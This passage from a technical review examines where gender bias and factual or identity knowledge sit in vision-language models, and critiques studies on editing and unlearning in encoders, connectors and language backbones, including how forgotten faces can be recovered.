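The results for InstructBLIP with other prompts also fit this. When the question mentioned skin and hair but neither gender nor occupation, the total effect was −0.042, yet each of the six layers tested had an effect between −0.258 and −0.274. These effects are nearly equal and each is about six times the total, so they look more like a constant offset than like the vision layers taking over from the language layers, which is how the paper describes them.

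Even without the error, the shares would be hard to interpret. As with the projector's output, fully replacing any backbone layer's output (α = 1) would account for 100 percent of the effect, because everything passes through it. With a 40 percent mixture, the share depends on how strongly the later layers respond to a partial change. A high value near the end of the backbone therefore doesn't show that the model stores gender bias there.

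### Why the two studies disagree

Weng and colleagues found the largest effect on the image side, and Zhao and colleagues found it on the language side, but the two studies used different models and measured different outcomes. Weng and colleagues counted objects that GLIP wrongly reported. GLIP is a detector with a fusion module and, unlike the model Zhao and colleagues studied, has no backbone that writes answers. Zhao and colleagues recorded whether their model agreed that a person was male or female.

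The most important difference between the studies is where they changed the input. Masking people changes the image, so any effect has to pass through the image encoder. A changed word in the question goes straight to LLaVA's backbone and can only have an effect there. Each study found the effect on the side, image or language, where it had made its main change. The results are compatible, and neither shows which part of a model learned the bias.

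A fairer test would change the gender in the picture and in the question separately, using the same model and measuring the same outcome. Even then, researchers would have to edit the weights to separate the effect of LLaVA's encoder from that of its projector.

### Training one side and freezing the other

In *Freeze and Reveal*, Kavuri, Karanam and colleagues (2025) edited weights by fine-tuning CLIP and PaliGemma2, a VLM that generates text answers. They used photos of celebrities whose features, such as a beard, glasses or a smile, don't fit gender stereotypes. They trained only the text side, only the vision side, or both. What they call the text encoder in PaliGemma2 is its language backbone.

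The next test used the VisoGender benchmark to check whether the models could tell the gender of people shown at work. Some pictures show one person with an object, and others show two people. The gender gap is the difference between the models' accuracy for men and for women. All figures are in percent or percentage points.

| Model | Part trained | One person: accuracy | One person: gap | Two people: accuracy | Two people: gap |
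|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | none | 94 | 6 | 56 | 30 |
| | text | 94 | 5 | 57 | 17 |
| | vision | 97 | 0 | 58 | 8 |
| | both | 97 | 0 | 63 | 7 |
| PaliGemma2 | none | 63 | 33 | 68 | 45 |
| | text | 99 | 1 | 75 | 7 |
| | vision | 40 | 3 | 56 | 18 |
| | both | 97 | 1 | 81 | 10 |

Kavuri and colleagues conclude that the vision encoder is the more biased part of CLIP and the text side is the more biased part of PaliGemma2. For PaliGemma2, the accuracy figures support editing the backbone. Training the backbone almost closed the gap in accuracy between men and women, and raised accuracy on pictures of one person from 63 to 99 percent. Training the vision encoder also nearly closed the gap, from 33 points to 3, but it left the model about equally bad at recognising men and women, with accuracy down to 40 percent, which is worse than guessing.

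Judged by the gap alone, either edit would therefore seem to work. The gap falls by 32 points after the text edit, 30 after the vision edit and 32 after both, which gives an interaction of −30. This resembles the result expected under the chain model, but it arises partly because the gap cannot fall below zero and partly because the vision edit damages the model.

In CLIP, the evidence for the vision encoder depends on the training method. With a method that selects about a third of the data by how stereotypical each example is, training the vision encoder reduced the gap for two people from 30 to 29 points, while training the text encoder increased it to 37. A third method, which subtracts the weight changes learned from stereotypical examples, damaged the model badly. Editing the text encoder this way left the smallest gap for two people (8 points), but average accuracy was 6 percent.

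The text side of PaliGemma2 is also larger, with 2.5 billion parameters to the vision encoder's 0.5 billion by Kavuri and colleagues' count, and they suggest that this is why editing the text side has more effect. If so, the result is weaker evidence of where the bias is. They take the side whose training reduces the gap more to be inherently more biased, which assumes that the model stores a bias in the same place where it can be corrected.

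### Six edited layers in LLaVA

Zhao and colleagues tested that assumption. They picked three language layers and three vision layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B and weakened each in turn by multiplying some of its MLP weights by a factor β. They then asked the model about 1,000 FACET photos, using the wrong gender in each question. The original model's average probability of answering "yes" was 0.326. The table shows how much the edits changed this probability, alongside each layer's effect in the replacement test.

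| Layer | Effect in the replacement test | Change, β = 0.9 | Change, β = 0.7 | Change, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| language 0 | −0.038 | +0.052 | +0.043 | +0.049 |
| language 16 | −0.069 | +0.001 | +0.003 | +0.010 |
| language 31 | −0.076 | +0.189 | +0.182 | +0.153 |
| vision 0 | −0.039 | +0.194 | +0.183 | +0.176 |
| vision 15 | −0.040 | +0.161 | +0.160 | +0.158 |
| vision 23 | −0.040 | +0.161 | +0.161 | +0.161 |

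Zhao and colleagues count an increase as a reduction in bias. On that reading, language layer 16 has the second-largest effect in the replacement test, but editing it removes almost no bias. Vision layer 0 has about half the effect of language layer 31 in that test, but editing either layer removes the same amount of bias. At β = 0.7, the correlation between a layer's effect in the test and the bias removed by editing it is only 0.33, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that their test doesn't identify the best layers to edit.

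With only six layers, the 95 percent confidence interval around the correlation of 0.33 runs from about −0.66 to 0.90, so the true relationship could be strong in either direction. The 0.33 also doesn't match the numbers in the table. Using the size of each effect, the correlation is −0.18, or +0.38 without language layer 16.

The outcome has bigger problems. By the paper's formula, the score is the probability that the model agrees that a woman is a man or that a man is a woman, so an increase means more mistakes. After the edits with the largest changes, the average probability is about 0.5, as expected from a model that can no longer tell men from women. Zhao and colleagues worried that a weakened vision encoder would produce more "no" answers, but that would have lowered the score instead.

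The result for the last vision layer is the clearest sign that something went wrong. LLaVA-1.5 takes its image features from the second-to-last vision layer, so editing the last one, layer 23, can't affect the answer. Yet the score rose by 0.161 at every edit strength. The paper acknowledges that the edit may not have reached this layer, but in that case the increase must come from another difference between the edited runs and the baseline. If the run for vision layer 15 has the same fault, nearly all of its 0.160 increase is an artefact too.

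The experiment is therefore poor evidence that sensitive layers make bad targets. It is also no evidence that they make good ones.

### Tracing facts in language models

The case against using location to choose where to edit is much stronger in text-only models. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, by adding noise to the vectors of each fact's subject, such as "Paris", then restoring the original activations in a few neighbouring layers at a time to see where this brought back the right answer. It then used ROME, a method that rewrites a fact by changing one matrix in one layer, to make the model give a false answer instead.

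At layer 6, where people normally apply ROME to GPT-J, a larger tracing effect went with slightly less successful edits (correlation −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. Across all layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success. Adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 percent.

ROME succeeds at almost every layer, so there is little variation in its success for tracing to predict. Its average score was 99 percent at layer 6 and above 96 percent at every layer tested except the last. The researchers also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening one, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2 percent of the variation in editing success. Tracing helped most when the task was to make the model give the right answer despite noise in the subject, which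 is almost the same as the tracing test.

The researchers' explanation is that every layer adds to the same running total, so an edit to one layer can override what five or ten others contribute, even if those layers store the original fact. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some happen to do so.

This could also apply to gender bias. If a backbone associates guards with men in its middle layers, an edit near the output might still suppress the word "he" without changing that association. The researchers limit their conclusion to short factual prompts in English and two fairly small models.

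### When knowing the location helps

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, argue that the problem is how the location is found. Tracing identifies components that affect the final answer, and these are often the ones that put a fact into words, so editing them can leave the fact itself in the model. The researchers instead looked for the layers that retrieve the fact.

They edited facts about which sport an athlete plays in two Gemma models and Llama 3. To find the retrieval layers, they trained a probe on each layer to predict the sport and chose the layers where its accuracy rose steeply. They then fine-tuned only the MLPs in those layers so that the model gave a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same number of weights in components chosen by causal tracing or at random, and they also fine-tuned the whole model.

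All the edits used a sentence such as "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of" as the prompt. When the researchers switched to multiple-choice questions, models edited in the retrieval layers gave the new answer more than 40 percentage points more often than models with the other edits. The researchers also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. Retraining brought back up to 63 percent of the forgotten answers after edits guided by tracing, but only about 20 percent after edits to the retrieval layers.

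Probing led to the same conclusion, because the early layers still contained the original sport for nearly all the athletes after edits guided by tracing. Guo and colleagues also found that such edits often did no better than training the whole model, which agrees with the results for GPT-J. When they changed the sport of every basketball player at once, location mattered less, and most of the edits performed about equally well.

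The two studies measure success differently. ROME's score mainly measures whether the model gives the new answer to the original prompt, and edits at many different layers can produce that. Editing the retrieval layers works better when the question format changes and after retraining, which are tests of whether the old fact is still in the model.

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) planted the knowledge themselves so that they would know where it was stored. They trained language models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of invented people, whom they divided into groups. Training on each group's details could change only that group's randomly chosen 5 percent of the weights in most of the model. They could then check whether an unlearning method changed the weights that held the details it was supposed to remove.

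The score for how well a method's changes matched the true location ran from 0.5 (unrelated) to 1 (a perfect match). On email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method, SimNPO, scored 0.515, and a simple method that had been given the true location scored 0.915. SimNPO still suppressed the addresses almost as well. The simple method did less damage to the model's general abilities, and fewer addresses came back after further training on other people's details. For phone and licence numbers, the two methods resisted this further training equally well.

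SimNPO's result shows that successfully suppressing knowledge gives little evidence of where it is stored. The simple method's result shows that knowing the true location is useful, at least when training has confined the knowledge to a known set of weights. Ordinary training doesn't do that, and Boglioni and colleagues note that knowledge in ordinarily trained models may not be very localised. Nobody knows which weights hold gender bias in a VLM, so a method for locating it can't be checked against the true location.

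How difficult an edit is depends on how much the knowledge to be removed overlaps with the knowledge to be kept, as well as on location. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) compares models that differ in this overlap, using the same data and the same three unlearning methods. Less overlap consistently allowed more forgetting for the same collateral damage. Gender is a hard case by this standard, because a model that should stop assuming a guard is a man still has to recognise whether the guard in the picture is a man.

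## Wrong facts and private knowledge about what an image shows

A vision-language model may call a barrier a ladder, or it may correctly name a private person in an uploaded photo. Developers can try to correct the wrong label through knowledge editing, which aims to replace one answer and leave everything else unchanged. Making the model lose the ability to name the person is a form of unlearning. In both tasks, an edit can act on how the model recognises what is pictured or on what it has learned about it.

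### A face, a name and a fact

Suppose a LLaVA-type model can recognise an invented cellist, Mara Lind, and has learned that her birthplace is Bergen. To give the birthplace of the person in a photo, the model has to link the face to the name and the name to the birthplace. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *MC-MKE*, write this as

(i, r, o) = (i, e) × (s, r, o), with e = s

Here i is the image, e is the person or thing the model recognises in it, and s, r and o are the subject, relation and object of a fact, such as (Mara Lind, birthplace, Bergen).

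The table shows which questions the model could still answer after each of three edits. The last column is for training that only makes the model less likely to write the name.

| Question | Face-to-name link broken | Name-to-birthplace link broken | Written name suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is this? (with photo) | no | yes | no |
| Is this Mara Lind? (with photo) | no | yes | yes |
| Where was this person born? (with photo) | no | no | yes |
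| Where was Mara Lind born? (text only) | yes | no | yes |

An edit to the encoder or the projector can stop the model from recognising the face, but the model still answers "Bergen" to the typed question, which bypasses both parts. An edit to the backbone can break either the link from face to name or the link from name to birthplace. But if a real model's training data included photos with captions about "the Bergen-born cellist", the model might link the face directly to the birthplace. Breaking the face-to-name link then wouldn't stop it from answering the third question.

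### Reliability, generality and locality

Most studies of knowledge editing in VLMs use measures from Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Can We Edit Multimodal Large Language Models?* Let f be the model, θ its original weights and θ′ its edited weights. For a picture i, a question x and a new answer y, each measure is the share of cases in which an equation holds:

reliability: f(i, x; θ′) = y

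text generality: f(i, x_r; θ′) = f(i, x; θ′)

image generality: f(i_r, x; θ′) = f(i, x; θ′)

text locality: f(x_u; θ′) = f(x_u; θ)

image locality: f(i_u, x_u; θ′) = f(i_u, x_u; θ)

Here x_r is a reworded question, i_r is another picture of the same thing, and x_u and i_u are a question and a picture unrelated to the edit. Reliability measures whether the model gives the new answer, generality whether it also gives it for reworded questions and other pictures, and locality whether its other answers stay the same. A model that gave the new answer to every question would score perfectly on reliability and generality, so those scores mean little without locality.

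An edit can also score well for the wrong reason. Zhang and colleagues describe a model that mistakes the footballer Messi for Mac Allister in a photo and therefore says the player is at Liverpool. Teaching the model that Mac Allister plays for Inter Miami would correct the answer, but the model would still misidentify Messi and would have learned a false fact. Zhang and colleagues therefore also measure consistency. If an edit makes the model recognise a photo as a different player, the model should also give that player's club when asked about the photo.

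### Editing the connector or the language model

Cheng and colleagues collected questions and captions that BLIP-2 had got wrong, then corrected the errors one at a time in BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4. To compare parts of each model, they edited either the language model or what they call the vision module, which was the Q-Former in BLIP-2 and the projector in MiniGPT-4. Both are connectors, so these experiments don't show what an edit to the vision encoder would do.

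One of the methods Cheng and colleagues used was MEND, a small network trained in advance to turn the gradient for one example into a weight change with few side effects. On BLIP-2, MEND reached a reliability of 99.4 percent when editing the language model but only 65.2 percent when editing the connector. They conclude that the vision side is harder to edit. They argue that changing the last layer of the language model acts directly on the output, while changing the connector only alters the language model's input.

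With ordinary fine-tuning, the language model had no such advantage. The table shows the results for questions about pictures, in percent.

| Model | Part fine-tuned | Whole answer correct | Tokens correct | Text locality | Image locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | connector | 60.6 | 61.0 | 100 | 8.5 |
| | last language layer | 57.7 | 58.0 | 21.7 | 3.1 |
| MiniGPT-4 | connector | 36.3 | 72.5 | 100 | 9.3 |
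| | last language layer | 0.1 | 70.1 | 72.6 | 15.8 |

The gap between the two parts under MEND may therefore have more to do with MEND itself, a method designed for language models. Zhang and colleagues found that MEND is very sensitive to its settings, especially when the edited part is small.

Fine-tuning on a single correction also changed between 84 and 97 percent of the answers to unrelated questions about pictures, whichever part was trained. Text locality was perfect after connector edits because text-only questions bypass the connector. *DualEdit* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports different results for the same fine-tuning baselines on BLIP-2. Image locality was about 89 percent for both parts, but reliability was only 24 to 25 percent. The training was presumably gentler, which protected the other answers but usually failed to make the correction. The choice of part made little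 difference to reliability in BLIP-2 in either study.

### Correcting recognition and correcting facts

Zhang and colleagues tested the two links separately. They tried to make a model recognise a different person or thing in 920 pictures, and they tried to change 982 facts. They edited InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-v2, whose connector is a single linear layer. The table shows the results of fine-tuning for the recognition edits, in percent.

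| Model | Part fine-tuned | Reliability | Locality | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | connector | 89.6 | 0.3 | 38.1 |
| | last language layer | 98.5 | 0.0 | 9.1 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | connector | 98.0 | 66.4 | 16.7 |
| | last language layer | 95.8 | 0.6 | 8.7 |

Consistency was two to four times as high after the connector edit. MEND also gave higher consistency in the connector than in the language model, although its connector edits made the correction less often. Zhang and colleagues conclude that editing the part that corresponds to the error may be better. A model that only repeats the new name fails the consistency test, because the right answer is a different word, such as a club or a birthplace. The model seems to have learned mostly this repetition from the edits to the language layer.

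The 38.1 percent in InstructBLIP is weaker evidence for the connector than it appears, because the edited model misidentified almost every unrelated picture, with a locality of 0.3 percent. It may have identified every picture as the new person, and its answers about that person would still have counted as consistent. In MiniGPT-v2, the connector edit left two thirds of the unrelated answers correct, but consistency was low. When the correction was put in the prompt, with no change to the weights, consistency reached 49.1 percent in InstructBLIP and 60.6 percent in MiniGPT-v2. The models can therefore combine a new name with what they have learned about it, but fine-tuning rarely gets them to do so.

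For facts, editing the language model worked better in MiniGPT-v2, with 91.2 percent consistency against 31.7 percent for the connector. In InstructBLIP, the two were close, at 90.4 and 87.6 percent. A connector edit could change these answers only because Zhang and colleagues attached a black picture to every text question. The connector may just have learned to produce the new answer for a black picture, and without the picture, LLaVA would still give the old answer. High consistency is also less impressive here because a model can pass by repeating the answer used in training.

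In *MMKE-Bench*, Du, Jiang and colleagues (2025) compared the same two parts on a wider range of knowledge. Some edits concern entities such as people and buildings, and others the meaning of something visible, such as a referee's gesture. Each cell in the table shows the percentage of correct tokens in answers about pictures, first for fine-tuning the connector and then for fine-tuning the last language layer.

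| Model | Entities | Visual meanings | Visual meanings, new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 27.5 / 35.8 | 35.8 / 30.8 | 32.7 / 30.7 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 33.9 / 41.1 | 46.5 / 44.9 | 42.3 / 43.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 38.7 / 49.5 | 51.4 / 48.3 | 40.7 / 47.5 |

In all three models, editing the language layer worked better for facts about entities, and editing the connector worked slightly better for visual meanings. With new pictures of the same gesture, the connector kept its advantage only in BLIP-2. In LLaVA, the connector's score fell by almost 11 points, so it had partly learned the particular picture used for the edit.

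### Separate edits for text and image vectors

Shi and colleagues edit both modalities inside the backbone and leave the encoder and connector alone. Their method, DualEdit, adds one adapter for the text vectors at layer 16 and another for the image vectors at layer 19, the layers where edits of each type had worked best. Each adapter replaces an activation h with

h′ = softmax(hW₁ (h_e W₂)ᵀ) h_e W₃

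where h_e holds the stored activations for the example being corrected, and W₁, W₂ and W₃ are learned matrices. The adapter thus reads the correction from the stored example. A gate compares the activation at the last position of the prompt with the one stored for the example, and switches the adapters on only if the two are similar enough.

The table shows the ablation on BLIP-2, in percent.

| Vectors edited | Gate | Questions: reliability | Questions: image locality | Captions: reliability | Captions: image locality |
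|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text | yes | 97.8 | 99.9 | 82.6 | 98.9 |
| image | yes | 95.9 | 99.9 | 94.0 | 100 |
| text and image | no | 98.3 | 72.0 | 96.9 | 92.1 |
| text and image | yes | 98.3 | 99.9 | 96.9 | 100 |

For questions, either edit alone is almost enough, as in the invented chain model, and the joint edit scores only half a point higher than the better of the two. For captions, the joint edit scores 2.9 points higher than the image edit and 14.3 points higher than the text edit. The gate protects unrelated answers and has no effect on reliability. Shi and colleagues write that it raised the average score for captions by 16.2 points, but the gain calculated from their table is 1.6 points.

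The choice of layers matters more than the choice of modality. Without the gate, the average score for questions was 91.4 percent with edits at layers 16 and 19, 74.9 percent with edits at layers 1 and 2, and 61.0 percent with both edits at layer 30.

DualEdit leaves the original weights unchanged, so the old answer comes back if someone removes the adapters. That is acceptable for correcting a mistake but not for deleting private information. The tests cover reworded questions and new pictures, but not whether answers to related questions are consistent with the edit. If an edit corrected the name of the cellist in a photo, a question about her birthplace might be too different from the stored question to open the gate. The model would then give the birthplace of the person it originally named.

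### Forgetting a face

Unlearning studies measure accuracy on the forget set instead of reliability, and accuracy on the retain set instead of locality. Lin and colleagues made Qwen2.5-VL-3B forget the faces of three public figures and tried to preserve its recognition of seven others. They tested the model by asking who was in a photo and whether that person was a particular named individual.

The table shows results, in percent, for seven of the settings they tested. "Forgotten" is the share of answers about the three people that didn't give the name, or didn't say yes. "Retained" is the share of answers about the other seven people that were correct.

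| Method | Weights it can change | Name: forgotten | Name: retained | Yes or no: forgotten | Yes or no: retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | | 22.7 | 81.1 | 2.0 | 99.1 |
| SimNPO | all | 99.7 | 0.9 | 15.3 | 46.6 |
| UNDIAL | all | 99.7 | 2.7 | 36.0 | 83.4 |
| WGA | all | 39.7 | 93.4 | 76.7 | 97.7 |
| RAZOR | encoder | 94.0 | 40.3 | 7.0 | 95.0 |
| HFRU | encoder | 99.7 | 99.1 | 96.0 | 99.4 |
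| MMUnlearner | a selected subset | 100 | 86.9 | 59.0 | 99.3 |

After UNDIAL, the model hardly named anyone, but it still confirmed the identity of the people it was meant to forget in 64 percent of cases. This resembles the last column of the cellist example, where the edit suppresses the written name but leaves recognition intact. Lin and colleagues explain that such methods mainly make the name's words less probable, while an encoder edit changes the visual information.

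HFRU has by far the best results. It first trains the encoder on wrong labels, so the model no longer connects the face to the name. It then uses reinforcement learning to reward a sensible general description in place of the name, which discourages the model from naming someone else.

These results are stronger evidence for HFRU than for editing the encoder in general. Lin and colleagues tested no method that changes only the backbone, and the methods that train all the weights can change the encoder too. RAZOR edited the encoder and did badly on the yes-or-no questions, so the training method must matter a great deal. Several of the researchers also developed HFRU, and they took the three types of question from the paper that introduced it.

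The methods differ in what can be recovered afterwards. Editing the encoder doesn't change what the backbone has learned about the person, so typed questions that use the name still work, and anyone with the original encoder can restore it. Training all the weights can in principle remove both links, but in these experiments it often destroyed the model's ability to name anyone or left the yes-or-no recognition largely in place. Vague hints about a person's career brought back some names after several methods of different types, but not after HFRU or MMUnlearner.

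Retraining undid more of the forgetting. The model edited with HFRU at first failed to confirm the forgotten identities in 96.0 percent of cases. After further training on 1 percent of the forget set, about a dozen photos, that figure fell to 38.7 percent, though the model still gave the name in only about 16 percent of answers. The yes-or-no result may exaggerate the recovery because every question uses the correct name, so a model that had become more likely to say yes to any name would get the same score.

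### Choosing neurons in both the encoder and the backbone

*Cross-Modal Unlearning via Influential Neuron Path Editing in Multimodal Large Language Models* edits a few neurons in both the encoder and the backbone, so that the model also forgets facts when it answers typed questions. Its method, MIP-Editor, goes through the layers in order and picks the neuron that adds most to the influence of those already chosen. This gives one path of neurons through the encoder and another through the backbone.

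To score a path in the backbone, the method raises its neurons' activations in steps from zero to their normal values and adds up the gradients of the right answer's probability. In the encoder, it uses squared gradients of the log-probability. It then sets the chosen neurons to zero and retrains only those neurons. The retraining preserves answers on the retain set and moves the activations for the forget set towards

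v = λ‖h‖u

where h is the original activation in one layer, u is a random vector of length one and λ sets the strength.

The table shows accuracy, in percent, before and after the edit. The forget set contained 5 percent of the people in MLLMU-Bench, a benchmark for forgetting personal information.

| Model | Forget set, with picture | Forget set, text only | Retain set, with picture | Retain set, text only |
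|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 39.2 → 4.8 | 49.6 → 9.6 | 37.7 → 58.2 | 47.2 → 36.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 56.8 → 38.4 | 50.4 → 36.8 | 51.6 → 47.2 | 52.6 → 47.3 |

In Qwen, the edit removed most of the correct answers to both picture and text questions, which an encoder edit alone could not have done. In LLaVA, it removed only about a third of the correct answers to picture questions and a quarter to text questions. The paper reports an improvement of up to 54 percent in retaining general knowledge, based on Qwen's rise from 37.7 to 58.2. Since the model couldn't answer these questions before, the retraining must have taught it new answers. The same model lost more than a fifth of its correct answers to text questions about the retained people. These results don't show how much the encoder path and the backbone path each contribute.

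### Keeping the projector stable

Garg and colleagues, who found that unlearning can destabilise LLaVA's projector, freeze each of its original weight matrices W and train an addition inside a sine function:

W′ = W + sin(ΔW)

Ordinary unlearning raised the condition number of the projector's second layer above a million, while the sine version kept it below a thousand. On a measure of how well image and text vectors fit together, where 2.5 to 3.0 is best, the sine version ended at about 2.7 and ordinary unlearning at more than 4.5.

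The effect on the model's answers was much smaller. After unlearning harmful answers, the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA refused 25.8 percent of harmless questions with the sine function and 30.3 percent without it. For the 13-billion-parameter version, the figures were 25.1 and 27.3 percent. Using separate losses for text-only examples and examples with pictures had already lowered the smaller model's refusal rate from 100 to 30.3 percent. An unstable projector therefore seems to explain only a small part of these refusals.

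Garg and colleagues also tested the method on forgetting people in MLLMU-Bench. With 5 percent of the people in the forget set, accuracy on questions about them fell from 51.7 percent to 45.6 with ordinary projector training and to 43.3 with the sine function. Accuracy on the retained people fell from 46.1 percent to 42.9 with ordinary training and to 43.2 with the sine function. The sine function helped more with 10 percent in the forget set, where accuracy on the forgotten people was 41.0 percent with it and 47.4 with ordinary training. The model still answered many questions about people it was supposed to have forgotten.

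### Forgetting without pictures of the target

In *SPACE*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) made LLaVA-1.5-7B forget particular kinds of fruit without using any pictures of them, as a developer might have to do after deleting the original data. They trained the model to name related fruits correctly, which changes weights it also uses to recognise the forgotten fruit. The model may then call the forgotten fruit by the name of a related one. If the same method were used to make a model forget a person, the model could identify that person as somebody else.

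The method keeps the vision encoder frozen and trains the projector together with adapters on the backbone. It penalises similarity between the image vectors and the name of the forgotten fruit. To protect the other fruits, it changes the gradient G for some of the adapter weights to

G′ = G U Uᵀ

where the columns of U are directions that the activations for ordinary pictures use little. Without this step, accuracy on related fruits was 52.4 percent instead of 62.1. Without the penalty on similarity to the name, the model still recognised the forgotten fruit 60.2 percent of the time.

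The full method lowered accuracy on the forgotten fruits from 74.2 to 5.4 percent and on the related ones from 67.9 to 62.1 percent. The projector and the backbone adapters changed together, so these figures don't show how much each contributed.

*SPACE* also reports results for celebrities, a case close to the cellist example. Recognition of the forgotten faces fell from 96.7 to 7.2 percent. Accuracy fell only from 88.3 to 86.7 percent on text-only factual questions, and from 91.7 to 87.5 percent on naming people from written descriptions. An edit that leaves the encoder frozen can therefore stop the model from linking a face to a name without erasing what it has learned about the person. However, accuracy on the faces of the retained celebrities also fell, from 93.3 to 74.4 percent.

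The researchers could still recover information about the forgotten concepts by training a new readout on the edited model's internal features. This is unsurprising, because the frozen encoder produces the same vectors for a picture as before the edit. The edit protects a person from users who can only ask the model questions, but much less from someone who has the model's weights.
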